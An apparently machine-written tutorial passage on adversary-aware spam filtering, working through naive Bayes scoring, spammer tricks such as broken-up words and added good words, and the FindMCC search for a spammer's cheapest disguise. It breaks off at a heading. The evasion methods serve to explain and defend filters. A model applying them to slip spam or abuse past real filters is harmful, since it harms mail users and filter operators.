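# Adversary-aware spam filtering: classifiers that anticipate the spammer's best modification

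## How a word-based spam filter decides, and the contest with the spammer

An adversary-aware spam filter takes into account how spammers will react to it. An ordinary statistical filter learns from sorted mail which words are typical of spam and which are typical of legitimate messages, then judges new mail by its words. A spammer who knows or can guess what the filter has learned will reword a message until it passes. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a filter that computes the easiest change for the spammer that would get each spam message through, then judges incoming mail on the assumption that the spammer has made that change.

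Adversary-aware filtering was developed to correct naive Bayes, then the usual method for spam filtering. Naive Bayes is simple enough to work through by hand, so a small example can show both what the filter computes and how a spammer can respond.

### Scoring a message by its words

A naive Bayes filter needs class priors and word probabilities, and it gets both by counting messages in a collection that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. The class priors are each class's share of the collection. The word probabilities are, for each word, the shares of spam and of legitimate messages that contain it.

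Take a filter that looks for only three words. Spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so both priors are 0.5. The word "offer" appears in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, "meeting" in 5% and 50%, and "thesis" in 2% and 30%. (The mailbox might belong to a university lecturer.) A message arrives that contains "offer" and neither of the other two words. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it is spam:

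P(spam | message) = P(spam) × P(message | spam) / P(message)

The same formula with "legitimate" in place of "spam" gives the probability that it is legitimate. Dividing one by the other removes P(message), which is the same in both, and leaves the odds:

odds = [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] × [P(message | spam) / P(message | legitimate)]

P(message | spam), the probability that a spam message has exactly this combination of words, is hard to estimate. Three words allow only eight combinations, and a few thousand sorted messages are enough to count how often each occurs. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) describes an early filter of this kind with 500 features, most of them words that a message either contains or lacks. That allows 2^500 combinations, far too many to count from any mailbox.

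Naive Bayes gets round the problem with an assumption: within spam, and separately within legitimate mail, each word turns up independently of the others. The probability of a combination is then just the product of the single probabilities, absent words included. For the message with only "offer":

spam: 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.7448

legitimate: 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.035

odds: 0.7448 / 0.035 = 21.28

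The priors are equal and cancel, so the message is about 21 times as likely to be spam as not. The word "offer" accounts for a factor of 8. The rest comes from the missing words, since half of the lecturer's legitimate mail mentions a meeting and this message doesn't.

The same arithmetic covers every message this filter can distinguish.

| Words in the message | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Odds |
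|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18.62% | 31.5% | 0.59 |
| offer | 74.48% | 3.5% | 21.28 |
| meeting | 0.98% | 31.5% | 0.03 |
| thesis | 0.38% | 13.5% | 0.03 |
| offer, meeting | 3.92% | 3.5% | 1.12 |
| offer, thesis | 1.52% | 1.5% | 1.01 |
| meeting, thesis | 0.02% | 13.5% | 0.001 |
| all three | 0.08% | 1.5% | 0.05 |

The independence assumption is false for nearly all real text. In a lecturer's mail, "meeting" and "thesis" will often appear together, and a filter that multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent counts some of the same evidence twice, which makes the odds too extreme. Sahami and colleagues did not believe that their filter's probabilities were very accurate, for this reason. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues call the assumption "usually oversimplistic" in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, but note that several studies had found the method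 surprisingly effective. A filter can classify mail correctly with inaccurate probabilities as long as the odds fall on the right side of the threshold between blocking and delivering.

It is convenient to take the logarithm of the odds, because the product then becomes a sum:

log odds = ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ ln [P(word i | spam) / P(word i | legitimate)]

The sum runs over all the words the filter looks for, and "word i" stands for the presence or the absence of that word, whichever is the case. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a study from 2005, point out that this turns a naive Bayes filter into a list of weights and a threshold. The three-word filter has these weights:

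| Word | If present | If absent |
|---|---|---|
| offer | +2.08 | −1.50 |
| meeting | −2.30 | +0.64 |
| thesis | −2.71 | +0.34 |

For the message with only "offer", the sum is 2.08 + 0.64 + 0.34 = 3.06, which is the logarithm of 21.28. "Meeting" and "thesis" are good words, meaning the filter counts them as evidence of legitimate mail.

A word's weight does not depend on what else the message contains. "Thesis" contributes −2.71 to the log odds of both a note to a supervisor and an advertisement for pills. A human reader would find the word out of place in the advertisement. The independence assumption makes the filter easy to train, but it also prevents the filter from detecting such mismatches, which makes it easy to fool.

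### Where the threshold comes from

Odds of 21 do not yet settle whether to block the message. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Dalvi and colleagues call spam the positive class and legitimate mail the negative class, so a false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks and a false negative is a spam message that it lets through. They give each of the four possible outcomes a utility, a number for how good the outcome is for the filter's side, with costs as negative utilities. Written as U(decision, truth), one set of values from their experiments is:

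- U(+, +) = 1 for blocking spam
- U(−, −) = 1 for delivering legitimate mail
- U(−, +) = −1 for letting spam through
- U(+, −) = −10 for blocking legitimate mail

Now let p be the probability that a message is spam and q = 1 − p the probability that it is legitimate. Blocking it has an expected utility of p − 10q. Delivering it has an expected utility of −p + q. Blocking is the better choice when p − 10q > −p + q, which rearranges to 2p > 11q, or p/q > 5.5. In general the filter should block when

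P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message) > [U(−, −) − U(+, −)] / [U(+, +) − U(−, +)]

The numerator of the fraction on the right is how much better it is to classify a legitimate message correctly than incorrectly, here 1 − (−10) = 11. The denominator is the same difference for spam, here 1 − (−1) = 2.

A message with only "offer" has odds of 21.28, so the filter blocks it. No other row of the table reaches the threshold of 5.5. The filter therefore catches 74.5% of unaltered spam and blocks 3.5% of legitimate mail. On the logarithmic scale the threshold is ln 5.5 = 1.705, and the message lies 3.058 − 1.705 = 1.353 above it. Dalvi and colleagues call this distance the gap. It measures how much evidence a spammer would have to remove or outweigh to get the message delivered.

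Earlier filters used a simpler rule. Androutsopoulos and colleagues block a message when its odds of being spam exceed λ, the number of missed spam messages that are as bad as one blocked legitimate message. Their rule assigns no value to correct decisions, so a ratio of ten to one would give a threshold of 10, rather than the 5.5 that follows from the four utilities above. The choice of λ depends on what happens to blocked mail. If the system deletes it unread, they think λ = 999 is reasonable, which matches the 99.9% certainty that Sahami and colleagues required before blocking. If the system returns it to the sender with a request to resend it to a private address, they suggest λ = 9. At λ = 999, their naive Bayes filter did better than no filter only with a vocabulary of 300 words, because a single blocked legitimate message outweighed the benefit of all the spam it caught. They concluded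 that the filter was not safe to use when blocked mail is deleted unread.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran their tests with penalties of 100 and 1,000 for a blocked legitimate message, which raise the threshold to 50.5 and 500.5. The three-word filter would block nothing at either threshold, since its highest odds are 21.28. A filter with hundreds of words reaches far higher odds, so it can still block spam at these thresholds, but each increase in the threshold reduces how far a spammer has to lower a message's odds to get it through.

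### Broken-up words and added words

Filters of this kind did well at first. Sahami and colleagues trained theirs on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that had arrived later. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of the messages it blocked were junk. Five years later, such filters were common enough for spammers to write messages to evade them. In *So Far, So Good*, the programmer Paul Graham (2003) observed that spammers can get past a Bayesian filter only by adding good words or using fewer bad ones. This means adding negative weights to the sum described above or removing positive ones.

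Spammers most often tried to hide words from the filter by breaking them up. In *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003), Tom Fawcett collected examples such as "v.ia.g.ra" and "Mo|ney Back Guaran|tee", along with words that had invisible HTML code in the middle. A person can still read these words, but a program that looks for the exact word won't find it. In *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003), John Graham-Cumming listed eleven tricks he had encountered while developing the filter POPFile. In the one he rated "dastardly", the spammer cut the whole text into vertical strips and placed them side by side in a table, so that the text read normally on screen but was stored as fragments in the source code.

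Most of this failed. POPFile stripped out the HTML comments and joined up letters that a spammer had spaced apart. Even a filter that did neither would soon learn the fragments as words in their own right, and they were damning ones, because legitimate mail does not contain them. In Graham's own filter "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" one of 0.9998. (The difference was unusually large for him, as he admits, because much of his legitimate mail was about spam and used the correct spelling.)

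Adding words is harder to counter, since the additions are ordinary words. At the beginning of 2003 Graham-Cumming was already finding them in white type on a white background, in header lines that mail programs do not display, and inside bogus HTML tags, one of which held a whole news report about arms inspections in Iraq. Another message contained a sales pitch for mortgages, which most mail programs show, and a passage about renting out vacant farms, which they don't. A year later Delio (2004), in *Random Acts of Spamness*, quoted Anthony Baxter, a developer of the free filter SpamBayes, who found a paragraph or two of "random blather" in at least half of the spam he looked at. Until shortly before, he had seen it in one or two messages a week. According to notes on a Microsoft talk, on a wiki page from Apache (2004), the foundation behind the filter SpamAssassin, the average spam message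 sent to Hotmail users used 1.33 tricks in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004. The obscuring of words had reached 20% by 2004.

Whether added words worked depended on which words they were. Graham thought random dictionary words "mostly a wash", because most of them had occurred in neither kind of mail. Graham-Cumming's 2006 review, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recounts his earlier test against POPFile, in which random words got only 0.04% of the altered messages delivered. Lowd and Meek averaged the weights of some 23,000 dictionary words in a filter trained on Hotmail messages and found that, on average, a random word made a message look more like spam. Their explanation is that so much spam by then contained random words that the words had become suspicious.

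Adding common words worked better than adding random ones, at least against some filters. For *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu made a thousand variants of one short spam message for each number of added words. When they added 100 words from a dictionary, SpamBayes classified 22 variants as spam, was unsure about 978 and accepted none as legitimate. When the 100 words came from a list of common English words, SpamBayes accepted 943 variants. Another filter, CRM114, let none through in either test. The experiment was small, with one source message and two filters, and Graham-Cumming mentions the objection that the test mail had very little header information, which real filters use heavily. Still, the results fit his overall reading of the published tests, that carefully chosen words can get spam past a filter but random words fail.

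The spammer's difficulty was knowing which words to add. Baxter pointed out that his own good words would be computing terms, while those of a friend who wrote about 1960s Corvettes would be quite different. Lowd and Meek called adding words typical of legitimate mail a "good word attack", which is also known as a word-insertion attack. Dalvi and colleagues study its most dangerous form, in which the spammer has the filter's complete list of weights and doesn't need to guess.

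### Data that change because of the filter

Spam also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. Fawcett's best example is the pack of playing cards with pictures of "Iraq's Most Wanted", which sellers advertised in a flood of spam in April 2003. The campaign soon died down, and the words specific to it lost most of their value as evidence. Machine learning researchers call this concept drift, and some learning methods follow it by updating the filter as new mail comes in. Domingos had co-written a paper on one of them.

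Dalvi and colleagues argue that such methods let the source of the data change over time but do not let the change depend on the classifier, as it does with an adversary. The card sellers would have used the word "cards" whatever filter their customers ran. But a spammer adds "meeting" to an advertisement only because the filter gives that word a negative weight, and would add something else if the weight changed. A filter that tracks drift learns each new trick from examples of it, so some of the spam has to get through first, and the spammer can then use the updated weights to choose the next trick. Fawcett had made the general point a year earlier that data miners treat the environment as something to learn from and do not expect it to "react in turn".

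Retraining is still useful. Lowd and Meek found in preliminary tests that frequent retraining was effective against word insertion, and more so when they gave the newest messages extra weight. But retraining can only respond after the spammer has changed tactics. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to automate, at least in part, the step of acting before that change. They saw their framework as a way to reduce the repeated manual repair of filters and did not expect it ever to replace that work entirely.

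### The two players and their payoffs

Dalvi and colleagues model the contest as a game. Each original message x has a true class y, spam or legitimate. The spammer's strategy is a rule A that assigns to every possible spam message x a version to send, A(x), which is x itself when the best choice is to change nothing. The spammer cannot alter other people's legitimate mail, so A(x) = x for all of it. The filter C receives only A(x) and decides whether to block it.

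The filter's side wants to maximise its expected utility:

U_C = Σ P(x, y) × [ U_C(C(A(x)), y) − Σ V_i ]

The outer sum runs over all messages and both classes, each weighted by its probability P(x, y). The first term in the brackets is the utility of the decision on the altered message, measured against the true class of the original. V_i is the cost of measuring feature i, and the inner sum covers the features that the filter uses. For spam this cost is practically zero, because looking up a word takes very little computation. Dalvi and colleagues include it for other applications, such as counter-terrorism, where finding out one more fact about someone may take staff and expensive equipment.

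Suppose the spammer does not modify any messages and there are no measurement costs. Half of the lecturer's mail is spam, and the formula gives an average of 0.7448 × 1 + 0.2552 × (−1) = 0.4896 per spam message. For legitimate messages, the average is 0.965 × 1 + 0.035 × (−10) = 0.615. The average over all mail is therefore 0.552. Delivering everything would yield 0, since each legitimate message would earn 1 and each spam message would lose 1.

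The spammer's payoff has the same form:

U_A = Σ P(x, y) × [ U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ]

Here U_A(−, +) is what the spammer gains when a spam message gets through, and W(x, A(x)) is the total cost of the changes that turn x into A(x). In the experiments, a delivered spam message was worth 20 to the spammer and a blocked one 0. In the simplest version, each added word cost 1. A spammer who needs one extra word to deliver a message that would otherwise be blocked nets 19, while one who would need 25 words does better to leave the message unchanged. The cost covers more than the effort of typing, since, as Dalvi and colleagues remark, a spammer will not change a message so much that it no longer helps to sell the product.

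The payoffs are not zero-sum. Blocking a legitimate message lowers the filter's utility by 10 but brings the spammer nothing, because the spammer's utility for legitimate mail is always 0. The model therefore leaves out attackers who want to make the filter unusable by provoking false positives. Graham-Cumming describes such attacks as a separate type, and Dalvi and colleagues list them among the variants their definition does not cover.

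The filter's owner first trains a standard naive Bayes filter with the utility threshold derived above, as if nobody altered any mail. The spammer then finds the best plan A against that filter by finding the cheapest disguise for each message the filter would block. Finally, the owner replaces the standard filter with an adversary-aware one, the best reply to A. Most of the 2004 work studies this single round. Dalvi and colleagues chose it over searching for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on alone, because they thought it was closer to how filters and spammers take turns in practice.

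### Five assumptions

Working out the spammer's move and the filter's response requires five assumptions. The first two are enough for the spammer's move, and the other three are needed only for the filter's response.

1. Each side has full knowledge. The filter's owner knows what a delivered message is worth to the spammer and what every change costs. The spammer knows the owner's utilities and the trained filter itself, down to the priors, the list of words and the probability of each word in each class. In the example, the spammer has the table of weights. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, and they defend it as standard in game theory and as an approximation, since each side can usually make a rough guess at the other's numbers.

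2. The spammer believes that the filter is unaware of being under attack. The plan A is the best one against the standard filter, and the spammer does not stop to ask how the owner might respond to it.

3. The filter's owner assumes that the spammer plays optimally. Every spam message that the standard filter would block, and that is worth disguising, arrives in its cheapest disguise, and all other spam arrives unaltered. Together with the second assumption this puts the owner exactly one step ahead. A spammer who thinks one step further breaks the second assumption, and one who is careless, or works from a different list of words, breaks the third.

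4. The training data are clean. The mail from which the standard filter learned its probabilities shows spam as spammers wrote it before they began to react to the filter. The adversary-aware filter needs those original probabilities, because it reasons from what the spammer wanted to send to what the spammer then made of it. By 2004 such mail was getting hard to find. If Lowd and Meek are right about why random words had come to look suspicious, then the spam in their Hotmail collection already carried the traces of earlier attacks. Tampering can also do real damage to a filter: Graham-Cumming cites an experiment from the same year in which common English words, added to the spam used for training and testing, cut the share of blocked messages that really were spam from 84% to 67%.

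5. The costs of changes obey the triangle inequality. Changing a feature from one value to another never costs more than going by way of a third value. If replacing "free" with "complimentary" costs 1 and replacing "complimentary" with "gratis" costs 1, then replacing "free" with "gratis" costs at most 2. Dalvi and colleagues argue that this holds in most real settings, because a spammer can always take the detour if it is cheaper. They also require that every real change cost something and that leaving a feature alone cost nothing. They do not require that a change cost the same in both directions, which is just as well, since a spammer can append "meeting" to an advertisement almost for free but may not be able to take out "offer" without losing the sale.

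## Computing the spammer's cheapest disguise

The only message the lecturer's filter blocks, which contains just "offer", has log odds of 3.06 and a gap of 1.35. Adding "thesis" lowers the log odds by 3.04, because the word's contribution changes from +0.34 when absent to −2.71 when present (the rounded weights give 3.05). Adding "meeting" lowers them by 2.94. Either word is enough to get the message through, which is easy for the spammer to see when the filter uses only three words. With 500 words, there are far too many combinations to try, and some changes cost more than others.

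### The problem as an integer program

Dalvi and colleagues state the spammer's problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. For every feature i that the filter measures and every new value v that the spammer could give it, the variable δ(i, v) is 1 if the spammer makes that change and 0 otherwise. The change costs W(i, v). Its gain G(i, v) is the amount by which it lowers the log odds. The spammer has to

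minimise Σ W(i, v) × δ(i, v)

subject to Σ G(i, v) × δ(i, v) ≥ gap

and, for each feature i, Σ δ(i, v) ≤ 1

The first two sums run over all features and all their possible new values, and the last runs over the values of a single feature. The spammer looks for the lowest total cost at which the gains add up to at least the gap. Gains equal to the gap are enough, because the filter blocks only messages above the threshold. The last line limits each feature to at most one new value, so a spammer can replace "free" with "gratis" or "complimentary", but not with both in the same place.

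Adding up the gains is correct only because naive Bayes gives a word the same weight in every message.

The solution is the cheapest disguise, which the spammer uses only if it costs less than U_A(−, +) − U_A(+, +), the gain from getting the message through (20 in the experiments). Otherwise the spammer sends the message unaltered and the filter blocks it. A partial disguise is never worthwhile, since it costs something and the filter still blocks the message. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) applies the same rule to its attackers. At a cost of exactly 20 the spammer would break even, and under the formula sends the message unaltered, although Dalvi and colleagues write elsewhere that their spammer may add up to 20 words at a cost of 1 each.

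### Why it is a knapsack problem

In the classic knapsack problem, a hiker chooses items of different weight and value so that the total value is as high as possible and the total weight stays within a limit. The spammer's problem looks like the reverse, since it asks for the lowest cost that reaches a required total. The two turn out to be the same if the spammer thinks about which changes to leave out. Take three possible changes, each to a different word, and a gap of 10:

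| Change | Gain | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 3.0 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |

Changes A, B and C together gain 21 and have a total cost of 9. The spammer needs a gain of only 10, so the omitted changes can have a total gain of up to 11. Choosing the omitted changes with the highest total cost is a knapsack problem with a limit of 11. The best choice is to omit A and C, which have a total cost of 5, so the spammer makes only change B, at a cost of 4.

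When a feature has several possible new values, those changes form a group, and the spammer may pick at most one from each group. This is the multiple-choice knapsack problem. *Multiple-Choice Knapsack with Small Items* (Pawlewicz, 2026) adds a dummy item of zero weight and zero value to each group, so that every solution takes exactly one item per group. For the spammer, choosing the dummy item means leaving the feature unchanged.

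Knapsack problems are NP-hard, so no known method is both exact and fast on every instance. *Who Should Have a Place on the Ark?* (2025) lists the multiple-choice version as NP-hard even with two items per group, which is the situation of a spammer who can only choose whether to add each word. But NP-hardness describes the worst case, and typical instances can be much easier. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) uses an NP-hard integer program to find the smallest set of features that explains why a linear classifier declined to decide. On ten public datasets, solving this program was faster than using an existing method that does not guarantee the smallest set.

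### When the spammer can take the best change first

A greedy method takes the change that looks best at each step and never reconsiders it. If every change costs the same, this finds the cheapest disguise. The spammer makes the changes in order of gain, largest first, until they cover the gap. If some set of five changes is enough, the five with the largest gains are also enough, so the greedy method never makes more changes than necessary.

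In *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2022) address the same problem to explain a naive Bayes classifier's decisions. They look for the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. In their example, the features contribute 6.43, 6.43, 5.90, 3.23 and 2.49, and the required total is 15.23. The two largest add up to only 12.86, so the smallest set has three features. Sorting the features takes nearly all the computing time.

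The spammer has to sort words by gain, though, not by their weight when present. Suppose the lecturer's filter had a fourth word, "seminar", which appears in 1% of spam and 12% of legitimate mail. Its weight when present is −2.48, lower than the −2.30 of "meeting". But most legitimate messages also lack "seminar", so its absence has a weight of only +0.12. Adding it gains 2.60, compared with 2.94 for "meeting".

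With unequal costs, the natural greedy rule is to take the highest gain per unit of cost first. In the example with the gap of 10, this rule starts with A and leaves 1 uncovered. If the spammer continues down the list, B comes next and the total cost is 7. A more careful spammer would count only the gain still needed. B and C can each cover the remaining 1, B at a cost of 4 and C at a cost of 2, so the spammer adds C for a total of 5. Both versions miss the optimum of 4, which is B alone, because A has the highest gain per unit of cost but falls just short of covering the gap.

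When each change is a yes-or-no choice, the greedy rule's disguise exceeds the minimum cost by at most the cost of its last change. This is because the earlier changes cover their part of the gap at the lowest possible cost, so together they cost no more than the best disguise. The possible excess is large relative to the total when the disguise consists of one or two changes, and very small when it consists of fifty. *On Approximating (Sparse) Covering Integer Programs* (2018) describes a method that builds on this by choosing low-cost items greedily and using exact search only for high-cost ones.

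Greedy search also came close to exact search in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026), which computed the cheapest way to get phishing websites past detectors that look at 30 features. With all features in use and a budget of 2 cost units, the share of sites still detected was at most 8 percentage points higher after a greedy search limited to as few as 50 queries than after an exact search.

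### FindMCC, step by step

When costs are unequal, Dalvi and colleagues find the cheapest disguise with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller versions of it and storing the answers. They call this disguise the "minimum cost camouflage" and the procedure FindMCC.

It needs whole numbers, so the user first picks a unit and expresses the gap and all gains as multiples of it. With a unit of 0.1, the gap of 1.353 becomes 14 if rounded up, and the gains of "thesis" and "meeting" become 30 and 29 if rounded down. FindMCC(i, w) then gives the lowest cost of reducing the log odds by w units with changes to the first i features only, together with the list of those changes. It works like this:

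1. If w is zero or less, the gap is already covered. The result is a cost of 0 and an empty list.
2. If w is positive and i is 0, there are no features left to change. The result is an infinite cost.
3. In all other cases, the procedure goes through the possible values of feature i, including its present one. For a value with gain g, it calls FindMCC(i − 1, w − g) and adds the cost of the change. It skips values with a negative gain, which would make the message look more like spam.
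4. The result is the cheapest of these options.

The spammer can always leave a feature unchanged, with a gain of 0 and a cost of 0. For n features and a rounded gap of W, the spammer calls FindMCC(n, W).

With changes A, B and C to features 1, 2 and 3 and a gap of 10, the calls that matter are these:

| Call | Cost without the change to the last feature | Cost with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
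| FindMCC(1, 10) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| FindMCC(1, 8) | infinite | 3 (A) | 3 |
| FindMCC(2, 10) | infinite | 4 (B) | 4 |
| FindMCC(2, 8) | 3 (A) | 4 (B) | 3 |
| FindMCC(3, 10) | 4 (B) | 2 + 3 = 5 (C and A) | 4 |

The last row compares the true optimum with the disguise that the careful greedy spammer chose. FindMCC finds the optimum because it computes the cost of both disguises before choosing one.

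If the procedure repeated every call from scratch, each additional word could double the work, and 500 words could lead to some 2^500 calls. Most would be duplicates. For example, adding one word with a gain of 8 leaves the same remainder as adding two words with gains of 3 and 5, so the rest of the search is identical. Dalvi and colleagues therefore store each result and reuse it. At most n × W pairs of i and w require computation, and each takes one step per possible value of the feature. The running time is at most proportional to W times the total number of feature values. With 500 words that are either present or absent, there are 1,000 values. A gap of 50 and a unit of 0.1 make W 500, so the search takes about 500,000 steps, which is trivial for a computer.

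This is consistent with the problem being NP-hard, because each extra decimal place in the gains makes W ten times as large. The method is therefore fast only when fairly rough values for the gains are precise enough.

Pawlewicz writes that the standard dynamic programme was still the only known algorithm of its kind for multiple-choice knapsacks before his own. The running time of his algorithm depends on the fourth power of the largest weight difference within a group, not on the size of the knapsack. *Simpler Algorithms for Knapsack, Subset Sum, and Min-Plus Convolution* (2026) reduces this to roughly the third power, with a small chance of missing the optimum. For a spammer, the difference within a group is the gain from a single change. If "thesis" has the largest gain in the filter, 30 units, its fourth power is 810,000, which is no better than the 500,000 steps above. The newer algorithms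 help when the gap is large and single gains are only a few units.

### Two ways to shorten the search

Some spam lies so far above the threshold that no disguise is worth its cost, and Dalvi and colleagues give a quick test for it. The spammer finds the change with the highest gain per unit of cost and multiplies that ratio by 20, the value of a delivered message. No worthwhile disguise can lower the log odds by more than the result. If the gap to the threshold is larger, the spammer sends the message unchanged without running FindMCC. At 0.1 per added character, "thesis" costs 0.6 and has a ratio of 3.04 / 0.6 = 5.07, so no disguise is worthwhile when the gap is above 101.

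The test misses many cases in which the spammer cannot succeed. "Thesis" and "meeting" together gain only 5.99, so this spammer could not close a gap of 10, but only the full search would show that.

Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, use a bound of the same kind to guide a search. They treat every possible version of an example as a point in a network and every change as a link with a cost, then look for the cheapest route to a version that the classifier accepts. For a linear classifier, the remaining distance to the threshold divided by the largest weight gives a lower bound on the cost of the rest of the route. This bound lets the search try the most promising routes first and still guarantee finding the cheapest. On a Twitter bot detector, the search examined up to 32 times fewer versions than one without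 the bound.

Dalvi and colleagues' other shortcut removes inferior changes before the search begins, which matters when features have many possible values. If several synonyms for "free" cost the same, the spammer needs to consider only the one with the largest gain. Pawlewicz's stricter version also removes any synonym that costs more than another without a larger gain.

Dalvi and colleagues go one step further. At each cost level they sort the remaining changes by gain, keep just enough of them to cover the gap, and discard the others. (The published inequalities for this step seem to contain a misprint, but this is the reading that makes sense.) They write that it is "easy to see" that the optimal solution survives, but it doesn't always. Suppose the gap is 19 and the spammer has these options:

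- replacing "free" gains 10 for a cost of 1, or 12 for a cost of 3
- replacing "cheap" gains 6 for a cost of 1, or 8 for a cost of 3
- replacing "sale" gains 6 for a cost of 3

Changing "free" and "cheap" at a cost of 3 each gains 20 in total, which covers the gap, so the rule discards the change to "sale". The best remaining disguise costs 6. However, the lower-cost replacements for "free" and "cheap", combined with the change to "sale", gain 22 at a cost of 5. The rule fails here because it doesn't account for words that have already been changed at a different cost and are no longer available. Pawlewicz's algorithm keeps spare candidates for this reason.

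The error could not have affected the 2004 results. It occurs only when a feature can change to several new values with different costs, and in those tests a spammer could either add a word at one fixed cost or choose among synonyms that all had a cost of 1.

Choosing which words to add to disguise a message took less than 5 milliseconds per message when every word carried the same penalty and a greedy search was enough. When the penalty depended on word length, it took about 500 milliseconds on average, and messages with log odds above 50 took longer. Both times are short enough for the filter's owner, who must run the same computation to predict what the spammer will send.

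### The spammer's move against the three-word filter

At 0.1 per character, adding "thesis" costs 0.6, adding "meeting" costs 0.7 and adding both costs 1.3. Any of the three would close the gap, so the spammer adds "thesis", which costs least. The log odds fall from 3.06 to 0.01, below the threshold of 1.70, and the message gets through for a net gain of 19.4. This lowers the log odds by more than twice as much as necessary, but the filter's vocabulary has no shorter word that would work.

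All other spam already passes this filter, so it goes out unchanged. Messages with both "offer" and "thesis", which used to make up 1.5% of spam, now make up 76%, and "offer" alone no longer occurs in spam. The standard filter now catches no spam but still blocks the 3.5% of legitimate messages that contain only "offer", and its average utility drops from 0.552 to −0.19. The spammer's average payoff per spam message rises from 5.1 to 19.6.

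If every added word cost 1, "thesis" and "meeting" would tie. FindMCC keeps the first option it finds unless it later finds a lower-cost one, so the result would depend on the order in which the features and their values are listed. The greedy method would pick "thesis" for its larger gain. The filter's owner has to predict a single disguise, which is difficult here because both disguises work and cost the same, so the spammer has no reason to prefer either.

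### Choosing the changes, the costs and the rounding

FindMCC searches only the changes that somebody has listed. In the example so far, the spammer can add words but not remove "offer". If the spammer may also break up "offer", the predicted disguise changes completely, because writing "of.fer" gains 3.58, more than adding "thesis" does, at a sixth of the cost (0.1 for the extra character).

The costs are harder to justify than the list, because nobody can look them up. Allagan and colleagues base theirs on time. A change that the operator of a phishing site can make within a day costs 1 unit, and one that needs weeks of outside activity, such as building up web traffic, costs 4. With these costs, the median phishing site needed changes totaling only 2 units. When they multiplied every cost by its own random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, the median stayed at 2 in all 50 repetitions. Doubling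 the cost of the easy changes doubled the median, but the same three features were still changed most often. Ruling out some changes made a larger difference. When the feature set was reduced to eight and the slow features could not be made to look fully legitimate, 17% to 19% of the sites could not get past three of the four detectors.

The pattern is similar in the three-word example. Multiplying all costs by ten makes "thesis" cost 6 and "meeting" 7, and the spammer still adds "thesis". The spammer gives up only when the cost passes 20. A filter's owner can therefore misjudge the general level of costs badly and still predict the right disguise, but must rank the words correctly by cost, and "thesis" is only one character shorter than "meeting".

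FindMCC also assumes that the total cost is the sum of the costs of individual changes, so the tenth added word costs as much as the first. But a spammer who pastes in a whole news report adds the tenth word with almost no extra effort. The network of Kulynych and colleagues can represent this with a single link for the whole paragraph, but this makes the search larger.

A spammer can safely round the gap up and the gains down, because any disguise that works with the rounded numbers also works with the real ones. But if the unit is too coarse, FindMCC can miss disguises that would work. With a unit of 4, for example, the gains of "thesis" and "meeting" both become 0, and FindMCC finds no disguise at all. If the gap is rounded down instead, the same unit makes it 0, and FindMCC returns the message unchanged, which the filter still catches.

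Small errors also accumulate, since each change can lose almost a full unit. With 20 changes and a unit of 0.1, the spammer may cover nearly 2 more than necessary and change one word too many. *A Better-Than-3 Approximation Algorithm for Demand Matching via Knapsack Intersection LP* (2026) derives the unit from the error the user will accept. Its dynamic programme returns a set that costs no more than the true optimum and falls short of the required total by at most a chosen fraction. For 500 words and a fraction of 1%, it tracks about 49,500 totals. The filter would block a message with even a 1% shortfall, but the spammer can prevent this by aiming slightly more than 1% beyond the gap.

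## Correcting the filter for the predicted disguise

The filter's owner can run FindMCC just as the spammer can. In the lecturer's mailbox, spam containing only "offer" will arrive with "thesis" added, and all other spam will arrive unchanged. The standard filter has already learned from clean mail how common each original message is, so the owner can calculate how common each disguised message will be without waiting for examples of the disguise.

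### The corrected probability

The disguised messages, 74.48% of spam, join the 1.52% that already had "offer" and "thesis" but not "meeting", which makes 76.00%.

Dalvi and colleagues write this for any observed message x′, with P_A for probabilities after the spammer's changes:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam) × P_A(x′ | x, spam)

The sum runs over every message x that the spammer might have started from, and the last factor is the probability that the spammer turns x into x′. Under full knowledge the owner can compute the spammer's plan A exactly, so this factor is 1 if A(x) = x′ and 0 if not. Only the originals that end up as x′ remain in the sum. One of them may be x′ itself, and it helps to write that case separately:

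P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam) + I(x′) × P(x′ | spam)

Now the sum covers only the other messages that the spammer would disguise as x′. I(x′) is 1 if the spammer would send x′ unaltered, because it already passes the filter or is not worth disguising, and 0 if the spammer would disguise it.

For "offer, thesis", the sum has one term, 0.7448. The standard filter delivers this message, so I is 1 and the message's own 0.0152 is added, which gives 0.7600. For "offer" alone, the sum is empty. The standard filter blocks the message and a disguise costs only 0.6, so I is 0 and the corrected probability is 0. The other six rows of the lecturer's table do not change, and one of them stands here for comparison:

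| Words in the message | Share of spam as written | Share of spam as sent | Share of legitimate mail | Corrected odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| offer | 74.48% | 0% | 3.5% | 0 |
| offer, thesis | 1.52% | 76.00% | 1.5% | 50.67 |
| offer, meeting | 3.92% | 3.92% | 3.5% | 1.12 |

The threshold is still 5.5, so the adversary-aware filter blocks "offer, thesis" and delivers "offer". The standard filter did the opposite.

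### Why only one term changes

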